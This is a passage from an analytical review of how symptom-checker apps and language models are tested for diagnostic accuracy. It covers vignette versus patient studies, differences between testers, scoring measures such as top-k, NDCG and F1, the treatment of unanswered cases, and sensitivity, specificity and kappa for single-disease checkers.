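Few studies directly compare the same tool's performance on vignettes and on patients. *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders*, the study of 49 psychotherapy patients mentioned earlier, allows a rough comparison. Ada's top-5 accuracy with these patients was 69%, below the 77% to 84% the paper cites from earlier vignette studies. But the vignettes covered general medicine, so some of the difference may be due to the different illnesses. Real patients don't always produce lower scores, particularly when they are ill enough to have gone to hospital. The paper also cites a study of emergency patients in which another symptom checker, Mediktor, reached 91.3%.

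### A plain-language vocabulary for rare diseases

Tools for diagnosing rare diseases often use coded terms instead of free text. The standard vocabulary is the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of bodily abnormalities. In April 2023 it had over 13,000 terms and more than 156,000 annotations linking them to diseases, according to *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*. The terms form a hierarchy in which a term can belong to several broader ones. *PhenoDis*, a database of rare heart diseases, gives the example of calcific mitral stenosis, which counts as both a calcification and a narrowing of the mitral valve in the heart. A tool compares the patient's terms with those for each disease, and the hierarchy lets it give partial credit for near matches.

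Most patients would not recognise the medical terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). In 2018 Vasilevsky and colleagues therefore described a plain-language layer that adds everyday synonyms, so a patient can pick "wide-set eyes" and the software records hypertelorism. *Expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) knowledge base and resources* reports that about 36% of the terms have at least one lay synonym, and that these terms account for 60% of all the links between diseases and symptoms. The plain names must therefore belong mostly to terms that many diseases share. This helps coverage but is less useful for diagnosis, since a symptom shared by hundreds of diseases does little to tell them apart.

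The vocabulary deals with only one of the five differences. It doesn't help a patient report a valve defect that she can't feel, or stop her from choosing the wrong symptom as the important one. It can also add information, because some signs appear only at home, where a doctor never sees them. Work to evaluate the layer's diagnostic value was still under way when the *Expansion* paper appeared, so the paper's coverage figures show that patients could describe many diseases in these terms, but not that a tool would then reach the right diagnosis.

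*PhenoDis* cites an analysis of simulated data in which the similarity calculation was not overly sensitive to noisy or incomplete terms. If the simulation dropped terms at random, it was an easier test than real use, because patients tend to omit the same things, whatever they can't see or don't think matters. The 2025 pipeline for rare diseases used inpatient records from a Beijing hospital, so doctors had already examined the patients and written down the findings.

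### The person who enters the case

Meczner and colleagues measured how much the tester affects the result. They took 114 of the 139 vignettes from El-Osta's group and had three lay testers enter each one into Healthily under one of three sets of instructions. One group could interpret the vignettes freely. A second received a prescribed chief complaint for each case. The third also had to decline every symptom in the tool's follow-up questions that the vignette didn't mention, apart from synonyms and broader categories. If the vignette mentioned knee pain, the tester could accept "pain in leg" but had to decline "pain on walking".

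| Instructions | Kappa between testers, top diagnosis | All three testers got the same top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Free interpretation | 0.49 | 36 of 114 cases |
| Prescribed chief complaint | 0.66 | 62 of 114 cases |
| Prescribed chief complaint and strict rule | 0.72 | 73 of 114 cases |

Agreement improved with each restriction, but changes in the software may have contributed, because the three rounds used versions of the tool from June 2022, February 2023 and April 2023. Semigran and colleagues had reported agreement of 0.9 between testers in the 2015 audit, but had checked only a sample of their vignettes. When the free testers repeated the exercise about six months later, each got the same top diagnosis as before in only about half the cases.

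Even under the strictest instructions, the three testers' scores were 43.9%, 50.9% and 57.0% (50, 58 and 65 correct cases out of 114). A study with one tester could have reported any of these as the tool's accuracy. The 13-point range is as large as many published differences between rival products.

Some of the variation was human error. Some arose because the tool required testers to specify whether a cough was dry or productive when the vignette mentioned only a cough. One vignette mentioned several sexual partners but not whether the patient used protection, and all three testers answered that the patient had had unprotected sex. The investigators counted all three entries as departures from the vignette, corrected the text and ran the case again.

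The strict rule can also count against the right disease, because many tools treat a declined symptom as absent. In the invented clot case, answering "no" to the question about blood in the phlegm would make a clot seem less likely. Kopka and Feufel advise choosing "not sure", which avoids this where the tool offers that option. A third approach is to complete the vignettes beforehand. For *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, two physicians added details such as the onset of the complaint and the severity of the pain to the Harvard vignettes before a research assistant entered them. This reduces guesswork but also makes the cases more complete than most patients' accounts.

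Meczner and colleagues propose having several testers enter each vignette and checking their entries against the text wherever their results differ. Only faithful entries count, and if there are none, the testers repeat the case. In the researchers' own data, all three testers reproduced the vignette exactly in 35 of the 114 cases, and in 15 cases none of them did. With those 15 retested, accuracy was 56.1%, compared with an average of 50.6% for the three testers. The higher figure is a better measure of the tool's medical knowledge but a worse measure of what users would get, because users also misread questions and nobody checks their entries.

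A looser way to pool testers is to count a case as correct if any of them got the right answer, since the tool was evidently able to solve it. This raised the score to 63.2%, but such a score can only rise as the number of testers grows. If three testers were each right half the time and their errors were unrelated, at least one would be right in 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of cases. The real figure was much lower because the testers mostly failed on the same vignettes. These scores are therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of testers.

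Jungmann, Klan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of a Chatbot (Ada) in the Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, tested whether the user's expertise affects the app's diagnoses. Two psychotherapists, two psychology students and two laypeople read 20 vignettes about mental disorders and entered them into Ada. The app's diagnoses agreed with those of the vignettes with a kappa of 0.64. This kappa measures agreement with the vignettes' diagnoses, whereas the values from Meczner and colleagues measure agreement between testers. With only two people in each group, the study is a weak test of expertise, because two laypeople can differ as much from each other as from a therapist. Meczner's three lay testers got different results from one another even though they followed identical rules.

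### Cases from patients' own posts

Kopka and colleagues took their vignettes from patients. Their method, RepVig (representative vignettes), follows the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued that researchers should sample test cases from the situation they want to generalise to. Sampling this way keeps the natural links between facts. For example, chest pain and breathlessness most likely mean a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. An author who changes the age in a vignette can break that link without noticing.

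The researchers collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms and verified physicians reply. They drew posts at random until they had 45, with quotas to match the complaints people typically enter into symptom checkers. They changed only typing errors and units. They excluded posts that were too long, relied on a photograph, gave too little detail or described a problem a doctor had already seen. They rejected 423 of the 526 posts they read for such reasons, so the sample is tidier than typical posts on the forum.

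Forum posts have no confirmed diagnosis, so the study measured triage, using two physicians' judgments of how urgently each writer needed care. The 12 symptom checkers gave the right advice for 48.9% of the 2015 vignettes and 67.8% of the posts. Five language models rose from 57.8% on the vignettes to 67.6% on the posts, while laypeople barely changed (60.9% and 62.4%). The symptom checkers' ranking changed more than the averages. Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh, Ada from second to sixth and Symptify from joint third to joint tenth, while NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first.

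The figures don't establish that patients' own words are easier for software than textbook prose, and it would be surprising if they were. The symptom checkers' scores on the old vignettes came from a 2020 dataset with one tester. For the posts, two students entered every case in late 2023 and early 2024, and a case counted as correct if either of them got the right advice. The apps had three years to improve between the tests, and the scoring for the posts was more generous.

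The language models don't have this problem, since one person tested them on both sets within two days. Their gain comes from the mix of cases. The published scores for each level of urgency imply that the 45 posts comprised 30 cases for an ordinary medical visit, 13 for self-care and two emergencies, whereas the 2015 vignettes have 15 of each. The models recommended an ordinary visit for almost everything, so they were right on 95% of the posts that needed one and 6% of those that needed only self-care. If the three levels had counted equally, as they do in the vignettes, the models would have scored about 50% on the posts, below their 57.8% on the vignettes.

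Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which feature of the posts changed the results. But RepVig shows that a ranking of symptom checkers from one set of vignettes may not hold for another, which matters to a health service choosing between the checkers. A follow-up, *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, uses test statistics to select a subset of the posts for each kind of test-taker. Such a subset may measure ability more precisely, but it is no longer a random sample of what people ask.

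### Five ways of interviewing the same public

SymptomAI, the system that Breda and colleagues built, had both patients' own words and a diagnosis to compare with them. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they recruited users of the Fitbit app in the United States. About 40,000 enrolled, without payment, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation about their symptoms. Everyone talked to the same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of instructions:

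- In the base version, the model was told only to keep to health topics and to list conditions that might match. The user led the conversation, much as in an ordinary chatbot.
- A fixed interview worked through standard questions that doctors learn to ask, about the site, onset, severity and timing of the symptoms, what made them better or worse, and risk factors.
- A flexible interview covered the same ground but let the model choose the wording and skip irrelevant questions.
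- A dynamic interview left the choice of questions to the model, which gave its best guesses after every reply.
- A second dynamic interview was the same except that the model gave its diagnoses only at the end.

Participants could report a diagnosis from a healthcare provider right after the conversation or two weeks later, and 1,228 gave a usable one. Three family physicians reviewed the 517 of these cases that were available when the clinical review began. For each conversation, two of them each read the transcript, with the model's diagnoses blacked out, and listed five diagnoses. The third ranked the two physicians' lists and SymptomAI's without knowing who had written which, and then looked for the reported diagnosis in each.

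All four interviewing styles beat the base version. The two interviews built on doctors' standard questions had a combined top-5 accuracy of 77.5%, and the two dynamic ones 72.1%. The difference was not statistically significant. Breda and colleagues report an average gain over the base version of 27.57% but do not specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. Since the interviews averaged about 75%, the base version would have scored about 59% if the gain is relative, or 47% if it is in percentage points. Either would be a large effect for a change in instructions alone.

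Two features of the design may exaggerate the interview prompts' advantage. These prompts required a list of five diagnoses, while the base prompt set no number, so some of the base version's misses may come from shorter lists. The comparison also covers only people who finished a conversation and later reported a diagnosis. If long interviews put off people with vague complaints, the remaining cases would be easier than those in the base group, despite random assignment. Still, the direction of the result fits the headache example from Chouayfati and colleagues, in which two simulated conversations start with the same complaint. In one, the examiner asks about the scalp, jaw and eyesight and finds the arteritis. In the other, the examiner asks about stress and screen time and diagnoses tension headache.

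The physicians did worse than SymptomAI on the same transcripts. When only one of the two lists contained the reported diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about two and a half times as often as the physician's. The reviewing physician also ranked SymptomAI's list best in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. Breda and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the physicians could not ask their own questions. SymptomAI and the physicians did about equally well when the physicians were confident in their own lists, and SymptomAI's advantage came from the conversations that left the physicians unsure.

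Breda and colleagues also tested Gemini on curated cases and on survey answers from a panel of 1,509 American adults who had recently received a diagnosis.

| Material | Cases | Average length in words | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short vignettes written for testing symptom checkers | 50 | 78 | 91.5% |
| Case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 301 | 1,043 | 81.6% |
| Survey panel's written answers | 1,509 | 422 | 77.7% |
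| Fitbit users' conversations | 1,228 | 748 | 72.6% |

The paper's main text gives the last two percentages the other way round, with 77.7% for the Fitbit users. The table above follows the appendix, where the breakdown by type of illness adds up to 892 matches among the 1,228 Fitbit users (72.6%).

The shortest texts produced the best score, so the number of words doesn't explain the results. Nearly all of the 78 words in a vignette point towards the diagnosis. The survey panel's score falls in between, as does the kind of input it gave. Its members answered structured questions in their own words, but after learning their diagnosis. Although the survey asked them to think back to when their symptoms began, hindsight may still have led them to mention the symptoms that fit the diagnosis.

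### Poorer information or poorer handling

The tool scored 19 points lower on Fitbit users' conversations than on the short vignettes. This gap shows that a score on formal cases overstates how well the tool will work for the public, and the randomised study by Bean and colleagues found a far larger gap when laypeople relayed vignettes to chatbots. The cause is harder to establish. The patient's account may contain less of the information needed for a diagnosis, which better questions would help to draw out, or the tool may make worse use of the same facts when they are given in everyday language, which would call for better language processing.

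Breda and colleagues' results suggest that missing information caused most of the shortfall. Asking questions raised accuracy, and physicians reading the same transcripts did no better than the model. Newer and larger Gemini models were only slightly more accurate on the transcripts, as one would expect if the transcripts lacked the necessary information. But some of the shortfall may have other causes. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% to 15% of clinical encounters end in a diagnostic error, so some of the reported diagnoses were probably wrong, and newer models would lose points on those cases too. The two sets also covered different illnesses.

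An experiment could separate the effects of wording and missing information by using the same patients throughout. Researchers would run the tool on each patient's own account, then on a clinician's restatement of it in medical terms, with no facts added or removed, and finally on the restatement plus the findings the patient had left out. Suppose the tool gets 70 of 100 cases right from the original accounts, 76 from the restated ones and 90 from the completed ones. Six cases would then have been lost to wording and 14 to missing information, so developers would gain more by improving the tool's questions than its vocabulary. None of the studies described here ran all three steps.

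## Scoring a ranked list of possible diseases

After setting the reference diagnosis and the match rule, researchers must turn each ranked list into a number. Most use top-k accuracy, which ignores how high the right disease ranks within the first k entries and what else the tool suggested. Other measures, several of them from research on search engines, take these into account. The choice of measure often changes which tool scores better.

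### Six measures applied to one case

Suppose a panel of doctors considers three diagnoses reasonable for a case. From most to least likely, they are A, B and C, so A is the main diagnosis. A tool returns the list B, D, A, E, F.

Top-k accuracy is the fraction of cases in which the main diagnosis is among the first k entries. A single case scores 1 or 0. This tool scores 0 at k = 1, because it lists B first, and 1 at k = 3. Many papers call top-1 and top-3 accuracy M1 and M3.

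Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the main diagnosis, or 0 if the list omits it. A is third, so the score is 1/3. Mean reciprocal rank, the average over many cases, needs no cut-off but mostly reflects the top of the list. Moving the main diagnosis from second place to first adds 0.5 to a case's score, while moving it from tenth to fifth adds 0.1.

Recall and precision compare the tool's whole list with the panel's:

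recall = reference diseases on the tool's list / all reference diseases

precision = reference diseases on the tool's list / all diseases on the tool's list

The tool listed A and B but missed C, so its recall is 2/3. Two of its five entries were on the panel's list, so its precision is 2/5. Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps*, call these measures comprehensiveness and relevance. They cite a much older test, *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, which compared programs for internal medicine on 105 difficult cases. No program scored best on every measure.

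The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.5. A tool can raise its recall by listing more diseases and its precision by listing fewer, and F1 is high only when both are high.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also takes account of the order. Each reference disease has a gain that reflects its importance, here 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and every other disease has a gain of 0. A gain counts for less the further down the list it appears, and the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is the total:

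DCG = sum of gain / log₂(position + 1)

The divisor is 1 for first place, 1.58 for second and 2 for third. B contributes 2 and A contributes 3/2, for a total of 3.5. The ideal list (A, B, C) would earn 3 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or about 4.76. NDCG is 3.5/4.76, or 0.735. Another common version replaces each gain with 2^gain − 1, which gives the main diagnosis more weight. The same list would then score 0.69.

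Now suppose that a second tool returns A, G, H, I, J for the same case.

| Measure | First tool (B, D, A, E, F) | Second tool (A, G, H, I, J) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.33 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| NDCG | 0.735 | 0.63 |

The second tool is better for someone at home who reads only the top line. A clinician who wants to know what else to consider might prefer the first. If the second tool returned only A, without its four wrong entries, its precision would rise to 1 and its F1 to 0.5, and its other scores would stay the same.

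The ranking of real tools also changes with the measure used. In the test by Gilbert and colleagues, Your.MD put the right disease first about as often as WebMD (21.5% of cases against 21.0%), and a larger share of its suggestions were relevant (40.2% against 33.4%). But WebMD had the right disease in its top five in 43.5% of cases, against 23.5% for Your.MD, and its comprehensiveness was 38.9%, against 14.3%.

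Recall, precision and NDCG all depend on how many diseases the panel put on its list. In one vignette from the same study, an eight-year-old boy has appendicitis, and the reference list includes six other diseases, from a urinary infection to a twisted testicle. Ada returns at most five suggestions, as Fraser and colleagues note, so its recall for this boy could not exceed 5/7. When the reference list is long, NDCG can also give a fairly high score to a tool that misses the main disease. With five reference diseases and gains of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, a tool that lists the other four in the right order but omits the main one scores 0.71.

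An average F1 can also be misleading, because some researchers calculate it from average precision and average recall instead of averaging the F1 of each case. Suppose one case has five reference diseases, and the tool lists one of them and nothing else. Another case has one reference disease, and the tool lists it along with four wrong ones. Each case has an F1 of 0.33, so the average is also 0.33. But average precision and average recall are both 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6.

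### Longer lists score higher

A tool's top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right disease is among its first k results, never falls as k grows. In the 2015 audit, according to KFF Health News, the symptom checker Isabel listed the right disease first in just over 40% of cases and in its top 20 in 84%. The Mayo Clinic's tool listed it first in only 17% of cases but in its top 20 in 76%. Isabel's top-1 accuracy was therefore more than twice the Mayo tool's, while its top-20 accuracy was only slightly higher. A doctor who worked on the Mayo tool told KFF Health News that the tool aimed only to include the right diagnosis most of the time.

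Including the correct diagnosis in the list is a reasonable aim if the list is short enough to use. A tool that returned 80 diseases for every complaint would have a very high top-80 accuracy but be useless, because a patient couldn't tell which ones to worry about and a doctor couldn't test for them all. Precision penalises long lists, but it also penalises sensible ones. If the panel accepts only one diagnosis, a list of five that includes it has a precision of 0.2.

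Scores are comparable only at the same k, and studies choose different cut-offs. The 2015 audit used 1, 3 and 20. Hill, Sim and Mills (2020), in *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice*, used 1, 3 and 10 for Australian symptom checkers. Gilbert and colleagues used 1, 3 and 5, as did *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*. Ceney and colleagues recorded whether the correct disease was first, in the top five or anywhere on the list. First-place accuracy is the only measure that all five studies share.

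Lists scored at the same k may still differ in length. McDuff and colleagues asked their language model for ten diagnoses per case and their clinicians for between three and ten. Clinicians working without help listed a median of six, so on a typical case the model's list had four more chances to include the right one. The model's top-10 accuracy was 59.1%, against 33.6% for the clinicians. The extra entries don't explain the whole gap, because the model was also ahead on the first diagnosis (29.2% against 15.9%) and at every cut-off in between.

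List length may explain more of another result in the same study. Clinicians using search engines and reference works put the right disease first in 24.3% of cases, and those who could also use the language model did so in 25.2%. Top-10 accuracy was 44.5% without the model and 51.8% with it, so almost all of the model's advantage came from diseases ranked second to tenth. Clinicians who used the model also wrote longer lists, with a median of eight entries instead of seven. Some of the added diseases were correct, which is a benefit, but top-10 accuracy doesn't penalize the wrong ones.

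### The score that guessing would earn

If a tool can name N diseases and picks k of them at random, its chance of including the right one is k/N. Five random picks from 20 diseases give a top-5 accuracy of 25%, while five from 1,000 give 0.5%. A top-5 accuracy of 30% is therefore only slightly better than chance for the first tool but 60 times chance for the second.

This assumes that the tool can name the right disease. If the diseases it can name account for only a share c of the test cases, guessing gives an accuracy of c × k/N, and even a perfect tool can't score above c. For example, a tool might name only 50 common complaints, which make up 60% of the cases. Guessing would give it a top-5 accuracy of 6%, twelve times what the tool with 1,000 diseases would get, but it could never exceed 60%.

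A program could also beat random guessing without any medical knowledge by always naming the most common diagnoses in the test set. Viral gastroenteritis is the main diagnosis in six of the 200 vignettes that Gilbert and colleagues used, and urinary tract infection in another six. Appendicitis, depression and pulmonary embolism account for three each. A program that listed these five diagnoses for every patient would have a top-5 accuracy of 10.5%. Your.MD, which asked about symptoms, reached 23.5%. The fixed list would probably do better in a general practice, where a few common conditions account for many visits.

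### Cases without an answer

Tools often give no list. Some refuse children or pregnant users, some don't recognise the complaint, and some respond to alarming symptoms with advice to seek help instead of a diagnosis. Researchers can count these cases as wrong or leave them out. Gilbert and colleagues did both, calling the results "required-answer" and "provided-answer" scores respectively. Their study tested eight apps and seven GPs, and Ada Health, which makes one of the apps, paid for it. The last column of the table below is the top-3 accuracy among answered cases, calculated from the other two columns.

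| App | Cases with a list of suggestions | Top-3 accuracy, all 200 cases | Top-3 accuracy, answered cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 48.6% |
| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 48.3% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 44.7% |
| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | 38.2% |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 62.1% |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 44.7% |
| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 36.4% |

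Babylon is sixth when unanswered cases count as wrong and second when they don't. Ada is first either way. The GPs averaged 82.1%.

Gilbert and colleagues consider the score over all cases more relevant to someone choosing an app, and it is harder to inflate. An app that answered only the ten easiest cases in a hundred and got nine right would score 90% on the cases it answered but 9% over all cases. Counting every unanswered case as wrong can be unfair, though. About half of Babylon's missing lists were for children under 16, whom the app did not accept for diagnosis, and that limit doesn't affect adult users. Declining to name a disease when the symptoms are severe may even be sensible if the app sends the user to hospital. Readers need both scores and the share of cases answered, and ideally the reasons why the app left cases unanswered.

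Coverage is easy to mistake for accuracy. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots in Analyzing Orthopedic Pathologies* put Ada's accuracy at 54% and physicians' at around 75%. It also reports that Ada achieved 99% accuracy in the study by Gilbert and colleagues, but that figure is the share of vignettes for which Ada suggested any condition.

Leaving out the diseases that a tool doesn't know has a similar effect to leaving out unanswered cases. Gilbert and colleagues describe an earlier study of Mediktor in a Spanish emergency department, which counted only patients whose discharge diagnosis was in the app's database. Mediktor's top-3 accuracy was 75.4%. They recalculated it for all patients and got 63.0%, while first-place accuracy fell from 42.9% to 34.0%. (One of the recalculated figures must be slightly off. Both scores gain the same extra patients in the denominator, so both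 should fall by the same proportion, but one fell by 16% and the other by 21%.)

The choice of cases can also favour one of the tools being compared. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* compared a new tool, MidasMed, with physicians and six other diagnostic aids on the Harvard vignettes, but excluded conditions on which MidasMed "had not yet been educated". This removed cases that MidasMed was bound to miss but the other tools might have got right.

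### A test with 400 vignettes and a test with 50

The largest of these studies is *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, which Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues published in 2024. All of them worked for Avey, a company in Qatar whose symptom checker was one of the six tested. Avey's doctors compiled 400 vignettes covering 266 diseases, and at least five of seven outside physicians had to approve each one. Three physicians, one of whom had reviewed the vignettes, entered the cases into the tools between November 2021 and January 2022. Three other physicians, all family doctors, read the same vignettes without the answers and wrote their own lists of possible diseases.

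The study reports seven scores: top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy, recall, precision, F1 and NDCG. It gives most results for the other tools as percentage differences from Avey, so the figures for Ada below are calculated from those differences.

| Measure | Avey | Ada | Average of three physicians | Best physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 67.5% | 54% | 61.2% | 72.5% |
| Top-3 | 87.3% | 71% | 72.5% | 88.2% |
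| Top-5 | 90.0% | 76% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Recall | 72.9% | 58% | 46.6% | 57.3% |
| Precision | 43.7% | 44% | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| F1 | 54.6% | 50% | 55.3% | 63.7% |
| NDCG | 76.6% | 63% | 61.2% | 73.5% |

Avey beat the average physician on five of the seven scores and lost on precision and, narrowly, on F1. Much of this pattern comes from list length. The physicians' accuracy hardly rose between k = 3 and k = 5, which suggests that they seldom wrote more than three diagnoses. Recall divided by precision gives a list's rough length relative to the reference list. By that estimate, Avey's lists were about 1.7 times as long as the panel's, and the physicians' about 0.7 times. Short lists also lower NDCG, which the paper presents as a measure of ranking quality. In the earlier example, a doctor who listed only the main diagnosis would score 0.63.

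First-place accuracy is the fairest comparison because everyone has one attempt. On this measure, Avey scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the average physician. The three physicians ranged from 49.7% to 72.5%, so a different three could have reversed the result.

The paper's relative differences make some gaps look enormous. It reports that Avey outperformed the five competing checkers by an average of 694.1% on the first diagnosis. Babylon accounts for most of that figure. It gave no list for 351 of the 400 vignettes and could not accept another 15, so it put the right disease first in only about nine cases, and Avey's lead over it came to 2,968%. Among the 34 cases that Babylon did answer, nine correct first diagnoses would be 26%, similar to WebMD's rate. (The gap between the best and worst checkers on F1 is 39.2 points in the abstract and 32.9 in a table, while the paper's other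 figures imply about 52.)

Hammoud and colleagues also recalculated their results with different denominators. When they kept only the cases for which every checker except Babylon had produced a list, Avey's relative lead on the first diagnosis shrank from 160% to 89% over Buoy and from 143% to 92% over K Health, but grew slightly over Ada, from 24.5% to 28.1%. Avey stayed ahead of the other tools on every measure except precision, on which Ada was marginally better throughout. Avey's top ranking therefore doesn't depend on how the study treated missing answers, though it may depend on who designed the test.

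The 2021 study by Ceney and colleagues was smaller but covered more tools. It ran 50 vignettes, 44 of them unchanged from the Harvard set, through 12 symptom checkers. It did not compare the tools with doctors. The tools put the right disease first in 37.7% of runs, in the top five in 51.0% and anywhere on the list in 54.2%.

These averages are based on 548 of a possible 600 runs. The other 52 were incomplete, mostly because of age limits, and counting them as wrong would lower first-place accuracy only to 34.3%. A larger problem is that the averages include tools that don't diagnose, which makes accuracy look too low. Ceney and colleagues report that three of the 12 tools gave triage advice but no diagnosis. The other nine could have completed at most 450 runs, so at least 98 of the 548 must come from those three. The triage scores are based on only 449 runs, which suggests that the researchers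 did leave out the tools that gave no triage advice when they scored triage. If all 206 correct first diagnoses came from the nine diagnosing tools, those tools listed the correct diagnosis first in at least 46% of runs and in the top five in at least 62%. This weakens the paper's conclusion that symptom checkers had barely improved since the 2015 audit, when first-place accuracy was 34%.

Ceney and colleagues also found that tools that asked more questions put the right disease first more often (R² = 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The link was much weaker for including the right disease in the top five (R² = 0.31). The larger study gives some reason to doubt that the questions themselves made the difference. Buoy and K Health asked about 25 questions per case, as many as Avey, but put the right disease first in only 26% and 28% of cases. WebMD asked fewer than three and put it first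 in about 25%.

Ada appears in all three studies, and its scores in two of them are close. In its own maker's test, its accuracy was 49% for the first diagnosis, 70.5% for the top three and 78% for the top five. In Avey's test, it was about 54%, 71% and 76%. Since these rival companies got similar results, it is unlikely that either badly misjudged Ada, even though each company's own tool beat the other apps in its own test. In the study by Ceney and colleagues, the highest score was 72.0% for the first diagnosis and 84.0% for the top five. Hammoud and colleagues attribute the 72.0% to Ada but cite it as a top-five score.

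## Agreement measures for a single disease

Top-k accuracy combines results for many diseases into one score, but some checkers look for only one disease, and a health service may care about only one. For endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb, the service would want to know how often a tool flags women who have the disease and how often it flags women who don't. Tests often measure only how often it flags women who have the disease.

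### Tests that include only people with the disease

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. A test that includes only people with the disease can measure only sensitivity. For example, a program that answered "heart attack" to every complaint would have 100% sensitivity in a test of heart attack patients, despite having a specificity of zero.

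*Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* tested the checkers with details from the records of 100 consecutive patients, all of whom had had a heart attack. The paper lists the absence of patients with chest pain but no heart attack among its limitations. It also acknowledges that two of the checkers could not name a heart attack as a diagnosis. For those two, the researchers accepted the most relevant diagnosis available, such as unstable angina, which may have exaggerated their sensitivity.

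Davies, Munro and Kotter (2019), in *A Novel Insight Into the Challenges of Diagnosing Degenerative Cervical Myelopathy*, tested four symptom checkers on a condition in which worn discs and joints in the neck press on the spinal cord. They took 31 typical symptoms from review articles and entered them one at a time. At least one checker listed the disease for 14 of the 31 symptoms, but it ranked in the top third of the list for only three. This matters because early disease may cause a single symptom. But the test included no cases of other diseases, so a checker could have raised its score by listing the condition more often. The symptoms are also not specific to the disease, and WebMD alone returned 151 conditions for them.

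Tests that cover many diseases usually have the same flaw, though it is less obvious. With a set of 45 vignettes, researchers check whether a tool lists pulmonary embolism for the one vignette about it, but not whether it does so for the other 44. A tool that listed pulmonary embolism every time would have perfect sensitivity for it and lose only one slot per list. Researchers could measure specificity from the existing output by counting how often the tool lists pulmonary embolism for the other 44 vignettes, since none of them is a case of it.

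### The four counts

Testing a tool on people with and without the disease gives four kinds of result. A true positive is a person with the disease whom the tool flags, and a false negative is one it misses. A false positive is a person without the disease whom the tool flags, and a true negative is one it does not flag. A two-by-two table shows the number of each.

*Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* (2023) is one of the few studies of symptom checkers to publish such a table. It tested three checkers from Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, each for one condition: endometriosis, uterine fibroids (benign tumours of the womb) or polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS, a hormonal disorder). GPs wrote 24 vignettes for each condition, some describing women with the condition and others describing women with something else, such as thrush, a urinary infection or pregnancy.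 Three other GPs then judged whether each vignette was a strong match for the condition, and their majority verdict became the reference. The checkers also gave yes-or-no answers.

| Endometriosis checker | GPs: strong match | GPs: weak or no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: strong match | 9 true positives | 2 false positives | 11 |
| Checker: weak or no match | 2 false negatives | 11 true negatives | 13 |
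| Total | 11 | 13 | 24 |

The usual measures are all fractions of these counts. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the 95% intervals below are calculated from its counts using Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Measure | Formula | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | (true positives + true negatives) / all cases | 20/24 = 83% | 64% to 93% |
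| Sensitivity | true positives / everyone with the disease | 9/11 = 82% | 52% to 95% |
| Specificity | true negatives / everyone without the disease | 11/13 = 85% | 58% to 96% |
| Positive predictive value | true positives / everyone flagged | 9/11 = 82% | 52% to 95% |
| Negative predictive value | true negatives / everyone not flagged | 11/13 = 85% | 58% to 96% |

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are equal here only because the checker happened to flag as many women as the GPs did. Sensitivity is the chance that the checker flags a woman who has endometriosis. Positive predictive value is the chance that a woman it flags has the disease, which is what she will want to know.

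The intervals are wide because each measure depends on 11 or 13 vignettes. One more miss would have lowered sensitivity from 82% to 73%. The fibroids checker did almost exactly as well as the endometriosis checker, with 11 true positives, two errors of each kind and nine true negatives. The PCOS checker caught all 12 positive cases, but the interval for its sensitivity still runs from 76% to 100%. It also wrongly flagged three of the 12 negative cases, for a specificity of 75%. (The paper's text puts specificity above 81% for all three conditions, which its own table contradicts.)

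Percent agreement gives credit for answers that would have matched by luck. Kappa subtracts that credit:

kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if the two sources' answers were independent, with each source keeping its own rate of positive answers. The GPs and the checker each gave a positive answer in 11 of 24 cases. By chance, both answers would be positive in 11/24 × 11/24 of cases and negative in 13/24 × 13/24, so *e* is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.66, with a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.96. For the PCOS checker, kappa is 0.75.

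Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale by Landis and Koch. Values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial and above that as almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. On their scale, agreement between the endometriosis checker and the GPs was substantial, though the interval runs from fair to almost perfect.

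As in other vignette tests, the checker and the GPs drew on similar medical literature, so they would probably have agreed to some extent even if neither could recognise endometriosis in a real woman.

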